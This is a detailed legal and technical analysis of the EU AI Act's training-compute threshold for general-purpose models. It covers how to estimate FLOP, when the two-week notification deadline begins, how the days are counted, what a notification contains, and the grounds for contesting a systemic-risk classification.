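The 85% figure for continued pre-training is well above the usual range. It may be the share of time the chips were busy, which monitoring software often reports. The formula requires the share of peak arithmetic that goes into training the model, and a busy chip can run far below its peak speed. A provider that uses busy time instead could overstate its compute by a factor of two or more.

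The Thomson total also omits the compute used to train the Qwen weights. Chen and colleagues compare 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP with the 10^25 threshold and conclude that the stricter rules do not apply. They should have used the one-third rule for outside modifiers instead.

H depends on numerical precision, because halving the length of the numbers a chip works with makes them less exact but roughly doubles its speed. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. If the cluster in the example used 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones and still achieved 40% of the peak, its total would be about 6.2 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues support equal counting because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at either precision. They suggest that a provider who cannot separate the formats in a mixed-precision run use the peak speed of the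 shortest one, which overestimates the total.

### Estimating from the architecture

The other method counts operations from the design of the model. For a dense transformer, the standard type of language model in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the approximation is:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words or fragments of words that a model reads. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about four. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

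A provider can use the formula to calculate training compute before training starts, without guessing how well the chips will perform. But the formula fails for several kinds of model.

A mixture-of-experts model consists of many subnetworks and sends each token through only a few of them. For such a model, P should be the number of parameters active for each token, as Erben and colleagues explain. Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. Training it on a trillion tokens takes about 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the full parameter count would give 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 23 times too much.

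If a developer freezes part of a model and trains only the rest, the frozen parameters each require about four operations per token instead of six. Image models that apply the same parameters to many parts of a picture require a separate calculation.

The formula also underestimates compute for models trained on long texts, because it ignores the work of relating each token to the others in the text, which grows with the text's length. The Commission says in a footnote that this work is negligible if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. This looks like a mistake, since practically every language model meets that condition. The 2020 scaling laws paper that the footnote cites compares the context with the model's width, which is the number of values the model carries for each token. By that paper's formula, a model 16,000 values wide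 needs about 4% more compute than 6PD when it trains on 8,000 tokens at a time, and about 68% more when it trains on 131,000.

The effect on the total is usually modest, because developers use very long texts for only a small part of training. About 5% of the training of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open 2024 model, used texts of 131,000 tokens. Erben and colleagues estimate its total training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed calculation.

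The two methods sometimes give different results. Erben and colleagues found that, across 23 estimates, they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommended that providers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. The Commission lets providers choose one method, but a provider near the threshold has good reason to calculate both figures, since a large gap usually means an assumption is wrong.

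### A borderline case

Suppose a company trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. It uses another model of the same size to generate 4 trillion tokens of private synthetic data, at two operations per parameter for each token. Then, during reinforcement learning, the model generates 2 trillion tokens of attempts and the company trains it on half of them.

| Work | Calculation | FLOP |
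|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^11 × 15 × 10^12 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 2 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^12 | 0.8 × 10^24 |
| Generating attempts in reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 | 0.4 × 10^24 |
| Updating the weights in reinforcement learning | 6 × 10^11 × 1 × 10^12 | 0.6 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 1.08 × 10^25 |

A company that looked only at pre-training would conclude that it was 10% below the threshold. The full total is 8% above it.

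The annex does not mention the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, so counting them is an inference. It follows from the general rule, since the model improves by learning from its attempts, and the attempts resemble private synthetic data, where even discarded samples count. Erben and colleagues reach the same result with a narrower test, which counts computation if its output depends on the model's current state and feeds into its training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and learning from it took about 10^11, so a rule that ignored the games would have missed nearly all of the computation.

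The total in this case is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP even without the attempts, so including them does not change the outcome. Publishing the synthetic data would change it, because the total would fall to exactly 10^25 and the presumption applies only above that figure. Scoring the attempts could raise the total again, because a reward model of the same size that read all 2 trillion tokens would add 0.4 × 10^24.

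Erben and colleagues proposed exempting minor work from detailed tracking if it makes up less than 20% of the total. The Commission adopted no such exemption, but the proposal would also have changed the result. Everything after pre-training, together with the synthetic data, comes to 17%, so the company could have declared 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP unless the regulator asked for more.

### The 30% margin

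The European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It allows this margin because exact figures are hard to obtain, especially before training is complete. Providers must document their method, assumptions and remaining uncertainty.

A best estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 can therefore be acceptable even if the true value is above the threshold, since 1.3 times 7.7 × 10^24 is about 10^25. How likely this is depends on how the errors are distributed. The figures below assume a normal distribution, with the true value within the margin 95% of the time.

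| Best estimate | Range within the margin | Chance of a true value above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25 | 5% |
| 9.0 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 | 23% |
| 9.5 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.24 × 10^25 | 37% |
| 1.08 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^24 to 1.40 × 10^25 | 69% |

The Commission's instructions for this range are not entirely consistent. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold only has to monitor its compute closely. But the Commission also says notification may be due once a provider can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to reach the threshold, and a 37% chance arguably meets that standard.

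A provider's estimate must reflect its best judgement, so the provider cannot use the 30% margin to lower it. For example, a company that estimates 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP cannot report 8 × 10^24 on the ground that this figure is also within the range. The estimate has to use the utilisation the company expects and include the post-training it plans.

A careful provider with an estimate in this range would calculate the total by both methods and replace assumptions with measurements as soon as the run produces them. Utilisation is usually clear within days. The provider would also set a compute budget for post-training and require approval to exceed it, since unplanned reinforcement learning can easily push the total over the threshold. If the updated estimate stays around 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, notifying is the safer choice. At 8 × 10^24, a written record of the calculation and continued monitoring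 seem enough.

Compute for pre-training is easier to predict than compute for reinforcement learning, where the company has to guess how many attempts the model will need and how long each will be. The variation in utilisation that Chen and colleagues measured is by itself wider than the Commission's margin.

### Reasoning models

This uncertainty matters more for reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train them, and these models use more compute per answer than earlier ones.

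Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that the 10^25 cutoff might miss the real source of some models' abilities unless regulators interpreted "cumulative" and "training" quite broadly. The general rule in the Commission's guidelines, which appeared some months later, addresses much of this concern because it includes reinforcement learning and the private data that developers generate for it.

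The amount of compute that post-training adds varies greatly. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 1% of its pre-training compute, while post-training took about 20% of the total for DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model. In the Thomson figures, reinforcement learning and its judge models make up 44% of the total, although the share would be smaller if the table included Qwen's pre-training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) records 763 chip-hours for the final reinforcement-learning run, out of about 53,000. Its total leaves out discarded runs, as the Commission allows, but it also leaves out the compute for machine translation. A count for the Commission would have to include that compute if the translations became private training data.

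Even a complete count may be a weaker guide to a model's capabilities than it used to be. Erben and colleagues calculate that one round of preference training for Tülu 3 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the model's total. The average benchmark score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. They warn that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept improving old base models with methods that use so little compute. In 2025 they saw no sign of this, but said they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

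Under any reading of the annex, the compute a model uses after release to answer users is excluded, because recital 111 covers only work before deployment. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, regards this as a loophole. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but if they are even roughly right, a model trained with a tenth of the EU threshold could match one trained with ten times the threshold. Ansari still considers training compute useful for a first screening, but thinks regulators should also check how companies run their models.

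Counting the compute used to answer users' questions would not work well for notification, because it depends on how many people use the model and how hard their questions are, which a provider could not know in advance. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests a lower threshold, for example 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning. This would keep the count simple, but regulators would have to define which models qualify. Most leading models now reason this way, so the lower threshold would in practice become the main one.

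## When the two weeks begin

Article 52(1), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the 10^25 FLOP threshold "is met or it becomes known that it will be met". Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the two weeks will often end before training starts.

### The wording of the time limit

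Providers must notify the Commission "without delay", and within two weeks at the latest. A provider that finishes its notification on the third day but holds it until the fourteenth to avoid distracting from a product launch has met the two-week limit but has arguably still delayed.

Article 52 is worded more strictly than comparable duties. For example, providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to the European Commission's FAQ on the guidelines, whereas Article 52 does not include the word "undue". A court would probably not demand the impossible, though, and the guidelines give no example of an unacceptable delay within the two weeks. A provider that wants to argue that its model poses no systemic risk has a good reason to use the whole period, because it must send those arguments with the notification.

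Under the words "is met", the two weeks begin when the model reaches the threshold, whether or not anyone knows it has. A provider that miscounts its compute can therefore pass the threshold and miss the deadline without noticing either. The Commission's guidelines allow a 30% margin, which should protect a careful provider whose figure turns out slightly too low, but the Act contains no such margin.

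The two weeks must start when the threshold is met or when it "becomes known that it will be met", whichever is earlier. The Act does not say which event counts when both occur, so a provider might argue for the later one. But a provider that knows its model will pass the threshold always knows this before it happens. If the later event counted, the words about knowledge would have no effect.

The paragraph's opening words, "Where a general-purpose AI model meets the condition", are also awkward, because a planned model does not meet any condition yet. Recital 112, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, is clearer because it counts the two weeks from when it becomes known that a model "will meet the requirements that lead to the presumption".

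### "Known" and "reasonably likely"

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider may have to notify before training is complete if it "can reasonably foresee" that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the requirement. This wording is broader than the Act's because it covers what a provider could foresee as well as what it knows, and what is likely as well as what will happen.

Recital 112 gives some support for including what a provider could foresee, since it says that providers "are able to know" before training ends whether a model will reach the threshold. Without such a rule, a provider could avoid the early deadline by not calculating the compute in advance.

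Lowering the standard from "will" to "reasonably likely" is harder to justify. The recital relies on planning and on compute that a company has already allocated, which are strong evidence that a model will reach the threshold. But "known" cannot mean "certain". Any training run can fail, so the early deadline would never apply if it required certainty.

EU privacy law offers a possible middle position. Companies must report a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming "aware" of it, where feasible. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, considers a company aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a breach has compromised personal data (*Guidelines 9/2022*, 2022). The comparison is imperfect because a breach has already happened and a training run has not. Still, "a reasonable degree of certainty" is a plausible reading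 of "known", and it is stricter than "reasonably likely".

The guidelines require more than the Act, but the difference matters only in a few cases. A company that plans to use three times the threshold amount of compute knows it will exceed the threshold under any of these standards. The procedure in the guidelines also depends on whether the estimate itself meets the threshold, so "reasonably likely" seems to mean roughly "more likely than not".

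The difference is greatest for conditional plans. Suppose a company approves 9 × 10^24 FLOP in February and will decide in April whether to add another 2 × 10^25. In February it does not know that the model will pass the threshold. But if it has reserved the chips until July and expects to continue unless something goes wrong, passing the threshold is reasonably likely. The best argument for the Commission's version is that, under the Act's wording alone, a company could put off "knowing" for months by dividing its approvals into small steps.

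The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) used a more familiar test than the one for notification. Some duties of companies that modify another developer's model depended on whether the modifier "knows or can reasonably be expected to know" the original model's training compute. That test concerns an existing fact, whereas the notification test requires providers to judge the future.

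A provider that waits until it is reasonably certain that its model will reach the threshold can defend its position under the Act, but it risks a dispute with the Commission to delay a short notification by a few weeks.

### Whose knowledge counts, and which event fixes it

The phrase "it becomes known" does not specify who has to know, and the guidelines don't settle whether it is an engineer, the head of the computing team or the board. Three events in the planning of a training run could set the date on which the two weeks begin.

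| Event | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Management approves the budget | It shows that the company is serious. | A budget often covers several models, as well as the cost of serving customers. |
| The company allocates chips to the run | Recital 112 mentions "the upfront allocation of compute resources". | The company may still change the model's design or the length of the run. |
| A responsible person signs off the estimate | It produces a figure and a clear date. | The company controls when it signs. |

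The most practical start date is the day the company signs off the estimate, provided it does so soon after it has the necessary facts. Suppose a company assigns 10,000 H100 chips to a single 90-day run on 4 January 2027 and signs off the estimate a week later. The run would pass the threshold even if the chips performed poorly, and the computing team could have known that on 4 January. The Commission could then argue that the two weeks started that day.

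A junior engineer's rough calculation should not count as the company's knowledge if nobody has approved the run, because the proposal may still be rejected. Once the company has approved the run, it is much harder to argue that only the engineer knew. A company can avoid this problem by making one person responsible for the estimate and requiring the computing team to tell that person about every large allocation of compute.

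This matters even more when a contractor trains the model, because the client has to notify the Commission but the contractor has the compute figures. The Act does not say whether the contractor's knowledge counts as the client's, so the contract should require the contractor to report planned and actual compute promptly.

### From the estimate to the notification

The European Commission sets out the procedure in its guidelines.

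1. Before the large pre-training run, the provider estimates the cumulative compute that it will use, including later stages such as fine-tuning.
2. If the estimate meets the threshold, the provider notifies the Commission without delay and at the latest within two weeks.
3. If it doesn't, the provider closely monitors both actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's lifecycle.
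4. If the total passes the threshold, or the provider learns that it will, the provider notifies the Commission then.

Because the third step uses the word "expected", a new plan can start the two weeks before the company performs any additional operations.

The guidelines set no minimum interval between the estimate and the start of training. A company could sign off its estimate on Friday 29 January 2027, start training on Monday 1 February and notify the Commission on Friday 12 February. It would have followed the procedure, unless the two-week wait counted as delay, but the Commission would learn of the run only on its twelfth day.

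Under Article 52, the provider has to notify the Commission but doesn't have to get its permission or wait for a reply before starting training.

### Counting the two weeks

The general rules for counting periods in EU law are in the Council of the European Communities' *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971).

- The day of the event does not count.
- A period in weeks ends at the end of the same weekday as the day that "initiates the period".
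- Weekends and public holidays count.
- If the last day is a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday, the period runs until the end of the next working day.

If a provider learns on a Monday that its model will pass the threshold, the deadline is the Monday two weeks later. One could argue that the period starts on Tuesday, the first day that counts, but a provider gains little by relying on that.

The 1971 regulation applies to acts of the Council or the Commission, so it may not cover the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted jointly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) largely removes this doubt. Its Article 12 applies the 1971 rules to time limits under the AI Act, except that periods start on the working day after the event.

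This change could give providers slightly more time.

| The provider learns on | Deadline under the 1971 rules | Latest deadline under the 2026 change |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 11 January 2027 | Monday 25 January | Tuesday 26 January |
| Friday 15 January 2027 | Friday 29 January | Monday 1 February |
| Saturday 16 January 2027 | Monday 1 February | Monday 1 February |

It is doubtful whether a provider can rely on the extra days, so a careful provider will use the earlier date. Article 12 of the 2026 regulation refers to time limits under the AI Act in general, but Article 1 limits the regulation to evaluations of models and proceedings that may lead to fines, and a notification is neither. However, if the Commission tried to fine a provider for notifying one day late, that would be such a proceeding, and the provider could reasonably cite Article 12 in its defence. The regulation has been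 in force only since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, an online guide to the text.

The same regulation has a stricter rule about delivery. The European Commission treats a digital document as received on the day it sends an acknowledgement, and as not received if the file is unusable or the Commission cannot verify the electronic signature. If these rules apply to notifications and the deadline depends on receipt, a provider that uploads a file late on the last evening could be a day late.

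Time zones can cause a similar problem, because the 1971 regulation does not specify which time zone determines when a day ends. If Brussels time applies, a deadline of 25 January expires at 3 p.m. that day in California. Providers have to send notifications through EU SEND, the Commission's platform for confidential documents, so first-time users should set up access well before the deadline.

Holidays can lengthen the period. If a provider learns on Friday 11 December 2026 that its model will pass the threshold, the two weeks end on Christmas Day, so the deadline moves to the next working day. Which days count as holidays depends on where the provider has to act. For a notification to the Commission, the Commission's own list of holidays presumably applies.

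### A run planned above the threshold

A company might sign off an estimate of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP on Monday 11 January 2027, when it has only just allocated the chips for a 90-day training run.

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 11 January | The company signs off the estimate. |
| Monday 25 January | Last day to notify |
| Monday 1 February | Training starts. |
| Tuesday 2 March | The total passes 10^25 FLOP. |
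| Tuesday 16 March | Last day to notify if only passing the threshold counted |
| Saturday 1 May | Training ends. |

The company has to notify the Commission a week before training starts. If the two weeks began only when total compute passed the threshold, the company would have 50 more days, and the Commission might not learn of the model until almost half of the training run was complete.

If the chips achieve 30% of their peak speed instead of the planned 40%, the run's total compute will pass 10^25 FLOP on about 11 March rather than 2 March. The notification deadline is still 25 January, because the company already knew on 11 January that the run would pass the threshold by a wide margin.

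The Article 55 duties apply from 2 March, so a company that notifies on 25 January has five weeks to discuss them with the AI Office.

### A run that passes the threshold later

In January, another company estimates that training its model will take 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP in total, including all planned post-training. The estimate is below the threshold, so the company records it and monitors its compute. By June it has used nearly all of that, but the model is still improving through reinforcement learning. Its researchers ask for another 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would bring the total to 1.06 × 10^25. The extra training would use about 6 × 10^22 FLOP a day.

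| Event | Date in 2027 | Deadline if the period starts here |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers ask for more compute | Wednesday 2 June | 16 June |
| Management approves the request | Monday 7 June | 21 June |
| The extra training starts | Monday 14 June | 28 June |
| The total passes 10^25 FLOP | Wednesday 30 June | 14 July |

The two weeks are best counted from 7 June, when management approved the extra training, so the company has to notify by 21 June. Until then the researchers only hoped to continue, but the approval gave the company a plan that would take the model over the threshold. Under the guidelines, the Commission could argue for 2 June if management nearly always approves such requests, because approval was already reasonably likely on that date. The date the extra training started doesn't matter, because the company learned nothing new that day.

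The answer is less clear if nobody has to approve the extra training and engineers let the run continue. The company could solve this with an automatic alert at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which the run would reach around 22 June. Management would then have to decide whether to stop before the threshold, and a decision to continue would start the two weeks. Without an alert, the company might not notice until the run had passed the threshold. The two weeks would then start on 30 June at the latest, even if nobody had noticed by that date.

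If a company intended to do the extra training all along, its January estimate should have been 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, and the two weeks started when it knew that. Internal plans and chip reservations would probably show whether it changed its mind in June.

### Plans that change

Article 52 does not explain what happens when a company changes its plans after the period has begun. The guidelines cover only one such case, so most of the answers below are inferences from the wording and purpose of the rule.

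**Postponed runs.** The Act doesn't limit how far in advance of the threshold the two weeks can begin. If the company in the first example moves its run from February to September but still intends to carry it out, it knows that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP. It should notify the Commission by 25 January and give the new date. If, before that deadline, it postpones the run indefinitely, it no longer knows that the model will pass the threshold, and the two weeks should start again when it revives the plan.

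If a company enlarges a planned run from 8 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks begin on the day it approves the larger figure. If it has already notified the Commission of a run of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP and then doubles it, the model was already over the threshold, and Article 52 does not expressly require a second notification. A short correction is still sensible, because the Commission would otherwise have the wrong figure.

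If the European Commission has accepted a provider's argument that a model poses no systemic risk, the provider must notify it again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. Doubling the compute could easily be such a change.

Suppose the company cuts its planned training compute from 3.1 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^24 FLOP on 20 January, before it has notified the Commission. The model will no longer meet the condition, so notifying would serve little purpose, but the company should keep a dated record of both plans. If it makes the cut in February without having notified, it has already missed the deadline on a strict reading. The Commission would have a weak case, though, because a model that never passes the threshold never "meets the condition" in the opening words of Article 52(1).

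**Abandoned runs.** A company that abandons a model before the deadline doesn't have to notify the Commission. If it has already notified, it should tell the AI Office that it has cancelled the training run. The Act has no procedure for withdrawing a notification, but a model that was never trained can't have high-impact capabilities.

A company could try to exploit this flexibility by calling every plan provisional until training is well under way. That would be hard to believe if it had already spent money reserving thousands of chips for three months, hiring staff for the run and preparing the data, since those commitments show that it has a plan.

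### Models in training on 2 August 2025

Some companies had learned months before 2 August 2025 that their models would pass the threshold, so counting two weeks from when they learned this would have put their deadline before the duty to notify existed. In its guidelines, the European Commission therefore counts their two weeks from 2 August.

This rule covers providers that, on 2 August 2025, had trained, were training or were planning to train a model with systemic risk to release in the EU after that date. That day was a Saturday, so the two weeks ended on Saturday 16 August, and under the 1971 rules the deadline moved to Monday 18 August.

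The guidelines do not say how definite a plan had to be. It makes more sense to include only plans detailed enough for the company to estimate the compute, as it must under the ordinary procedure, than to read "planning" literally and include a vague intention to train a large model in 2027. For a less definite plan, the two weeks would start later, once the company knew that the model would pass the threshold.

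The guidelines do not say whether providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have another two weeks to notify after the 2027 compliance deadline. Article 111(3) requires compliance "by 2 August 2027", which suggests that they don't, so they should notify by that day at the latest.

| Situation on 2 August 2025 | Latest date to notify |
|---|---|
| The model was already on the EU market. | 2 August 2027 |
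| The company had trained the model but not yet released it. | 18 August 2025 |
| The company was training the model or had a definite plan to do so. | 18 August 2025 |
| The company had no definite plan. | Two weeks after it knew that the model would pass the threshold |

The Commission invited companies that expected difficulties to contact the AI Office and explain how and when they would comply. It also promised particular consideration for companies that had never released a model with systemic risk. Neither offer extended the notification deadline.

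A company that missed the August 2025 deadline should not expect the AI Office to be as patient now. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's December 2026 article, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, infers from the requests that the Office expects providers to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk.

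### Is early notice worth it?

Early notice mainly gives the AI Office time to prepare. In the first example, the Office hears of the model at least 96 days before training ends. If the two weeks started only when total compute passed the threshold, it might hear 46 days before. The Office can use the time to assign staff, ask about the company's safety plans and prepare its own tests. The European Commission also encourages informal cooperation during training, which is possible only if the Office knows about the training.

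An early deadline is also easier to check afterwards. Companies keep dated records of budgets and chip allocations, but finding the day a model's compute passed 10^25 FLOP may require a detailed technical reconstruction.

The main objection to early notification is that some runs that companies report will shrink, fail or never start, and the AI Office will have spent time on them. Early notification can also weaken a provider's case against the classification, because the provider has no test results for the finished model before training. The Commission accepts forecasts based on, for example, the performance of smaller models, but these are less convincing than measurements.

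Companies may also worry about disclosing their plans too soon. The size and timing of a training run would interest competitors and investors, and a leak would do more damage months before a release than on release day. The Commission has a duty to keep such information confidential, but a company may still prefer not to rely on it.

These objections are fairly weak when a company has firmly planned a run. The notification mainly has to contain a compute estimate and the method behind it, which the company needs anyway, and a notification for a run that later fails makes little work for either side. The objections are stronger for conditional plans, where a strict reading of "reasonably likely" could lead companies to report runs they may never approve. In such a case, a company can tell the AI Office informally what it is considering and send the formal notification once it decides to go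 ahead.

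## What the notification contains, and how to contest the classification

A notification can fit on one page. Article 52(1) requires "the information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met", and the European Commission names two items in its guidelines:

- the estimated training compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25
- a description of how the provider reached the estimate, including the approximations it made where it lacked precise information

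The words "in particular" introduce these items, so the list isn't exhaustive. The Commission also needs to know who is notifying it and about which model. A provider can show that it met the two-week deadline by adding the date it learned that the model would pass the threshold.

Rounding can cause confusion close to the threshold. An estimate of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP rounds to 1.0 × 10^25, which equals the threshold, but the presumption applies only above it. A provider in this position should also give the unrounded figure, though the second digit means little because the Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%.

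A company that modifies someone else's model reports the compute it used for the modification, because that is what triggered its own duty to notify. It makes sense to also give the limit it compared this with, either a third of the original model's compute or the Commission's substitute figure.

### Filing through EU SEND

An authorised representative in the EU can file a notification through EU SEND for a foreign provider. A provider that has not yet appointed a representative will have to file the notification itself.

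The European Commission's web page about the guidelines does not list a notification form. It mentions a "template" with an explanatory notice, but this is probably the one for the public summary of training data. The page also links to technical guidance on EU SEND, which a provider should read before drafting, in case the platform requires a particular format. The page cites Articles 51(2) and 52(2) as the basis for notifications, but the duty to notify is in Article 52(1), so a provider should cite that paragraph.

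### A specimen

The sample notification below is for the borderline model whose compute came to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP. The company, the dates and the release plan are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 52(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 |
| Provider | Example AI SAS, Lyon, with the name and email address of a contact |
| Model | Example-1 (working title), a text model that the company plans to release in the EU in September 2027 |
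| Requirement | The model will exceed the threshold in Article 51(2). |
| Date of knowledge | 1 March 2027, when the head of computing signed off the estimate |
| Training compute | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP (1.08 × 10^25 before rounding) |
| Method | Calculation from the architecture, a dense transformer with 100 billion parameters. Training takes six operations per parameter for each token and generating text takes two. |
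| Pre-training | 15 trillion tokens: 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Private synthetic data | 4 trillion tokens, from a model of the same size: 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Reinforcement learning | Generating 2 trillion tokens of attempts: 0.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on 1 trillion of them: 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Approximations | The token counts for reinforcement learning are forecasts. The estimate omits the extra work of training on long texts, which should add about 2%. Simple automatic checks score the attempts, so scoring adds almost nothing. |
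| Accuracy | Within 30%, in the company's best judgement |
| Start of training | 15 March 2027 |
| Arguments under Article 52(2) | None |

The guidelines expressly require only the rows on compute, method and approximations. The breakdown by stage is worth including because it shows the AI Office which parts of the estimate are still guesses. If the reinforcement learning later takes twice as long as planned, the company can correct two figures without redoing the whole estimate.

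### What can wait

The provider does not have to send its technical documentation with the notification. It must draw up the documentation and keep it current, but it has to provide it to the AI Office only "upon request", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The same applies to the Model Documentation Form that companies following the Code of Practice fill in. According to *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on the law firm Sidley's website, a request must state its legal basis and purpose and may cover only the items that the AI Office strictly needs at the time.

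The guidelines also do not ask for the model's weights, access to the model, the training data or the results of safety tests. A provider could not supply most of these for a model that is still only planned.

### Deadlines that the notification starts

Under the Code of Practice's chapter on safety and security, a company that has signed the Code must finalise its safety and security framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before it releases the model. The framework describes how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risks in general. The company must give the AI Office access to the framework within five business days of finalising it.

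The Code also requires a model report, which covers the risks of one model and explains why the company considers them acceptable. The report is due by the time the model is released. A company can take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report immediately and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith.

Assuming a release on 1 September, the dates for the company that signed off an estimate of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP on 11 January 2027 would be as follows.

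| Date in 2027 | What is due |
|---|---|
| 25 January | Notification |
| 22 February | Final safety and security framework |
| 1 March | Access to the framework for the AI Office |
| 2 March | The total passes 10^25 FLOP, and the Article 55 duties begin. |
| 1 September | Model report |
| 22 September | Model report, if the company qualifies for the extension |

This arrangement slightly disadvantages companies that notify early. If the company notified on 14 January, its framework would be due on 11 February, 11 days earlier. The effect is small for a company that already has a framework from an earlier model, but a newcomer has to write one while preparing its first large training run, so it should start writing it before notifying.

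These deadlines do not apply to companies that have not signed the Code. The European Commission instead asks those companies to report how they intend to comply with the Act, also through EU SEND.

### Grounds for contesting the classification

A provider may submit arguments with its notification that its model should not be classified as one with systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. Article 52(2), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires these arguments to be "sufficiently substantiated" and to show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics".

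Read literally, the paragraph covers only a model that has high-impact capabilities but is harmless for some other reason. The European Commission also accepts the more direct argument that the model doesn't have those capabilities. It reasons that the Act defines systemic risks as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without them cannot pose such risks. This is the obvious argument for a provider whose model falls under the presumption only because of its compute.

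The literal version is much harder to use, because the Commission does not accept safety measures as a ground for contesting the classification. Even if a company shows that its model refuses every request for help with a biological weapon, the model still has the underlying knowledge, users may find a way around the refusals, and the company may relax them in the next update. If refusals were enough to avoid the classification, the company would also avoid the duty to keep testing whether they work. The company can still rely on refusals when it shows how it mitigates risks under Article 55.

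A provider might argue instead that its model has too few customers to have a significant impact on the EU market, but the number of customers is hardly a characteristic of the model, and the provider can change it quickly. It is hard to think of a highly capable general-purpose model that would clearly qualify for the exception.

Filtering the training data is a less clear case. A company that removes virology papers before training changes what the model knows, which is different from teaching it to refuse. The guidelines also invite providers to describe how they curated their data. However, the company did the filtering for safety, so the Commission may treat it as a mitigation. The model could also still be among the world's best at programming. The filtering is more useful as an explanation of low test results than as a separate argument.

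### Evidence about capabilities

The European Commission expects the provider to submit what it knows at the time about the model's achieved or anticipated capabilities, including benchmark results. If the model does not exist yet, the provider can forecast its results from smaller models.

Suppose a company forecasts its model's performance by training three small versions with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. They solve 22%, 35% and 48% of the problems in a difficult test, a gain of 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. The full model will use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 11 times as much as the largest small version, so it should score about 62% if the trend continues. If the leading models score 85%, the company has evidence that its model will be well behind them.

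The Commission could object that a straight-line trend fitted to three results may not continue. If the small versions received only pre-training, it could also object that the forecast ignores reinforcement learning, which can raise scores a great deal with little extra compute. The company should therefore forecast the finished model's score, give a range and explain what would have to be wrong in the forecast for the true score to reach 85%.

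The choice of tests also matters. If the leading models score 97% on an old benchmark and the new model scores 94%, the benchmark is too easy to tell them apart. Leaving out the model's best subject would be worse, because the Commission can run the missing tests itself once the model is available.

The Commission "strongly" advises providers to add other information that bears on capability:

- the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of training examples
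- how the provider curated and processed the data, and how it trained the model
- the types of input and output, the expected use of tools and the expected context length, which is how much text the model can handle at once

The last group helps the Commission judge whether a low score is due to the model or to how the provider tested it. A model may do badly on programming problems when it has to answer immediately, and much better when it can run its code and try again. The Commission considers how the compute a model uses to answer questions affects its capabilities, even though that compute doesn't count towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Providers should therefore test the model with the tools and reasoning time that customers will have.

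A contested notification therefore gives the Commission much more sensitive information than an ordinary one. The specimen above includes the model's size and the amount of training data, but a provider that used the hardware-based method could omit even those.

### Which models the Commission compares it with

Under the guidelines, the Commission asks whether the model belongs to the leading group on the day the provider notifies. It does not say how many models that group contains. A model ranked twentieth might be very close to the leader or far behind, so its rank alone would be weak evidence of whether it belongs.

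The best models keep improving, so this comparison helps a provider that notifies late in development. A model that would have been among the leaders in 2024 may be far behind them by the end of 2026.

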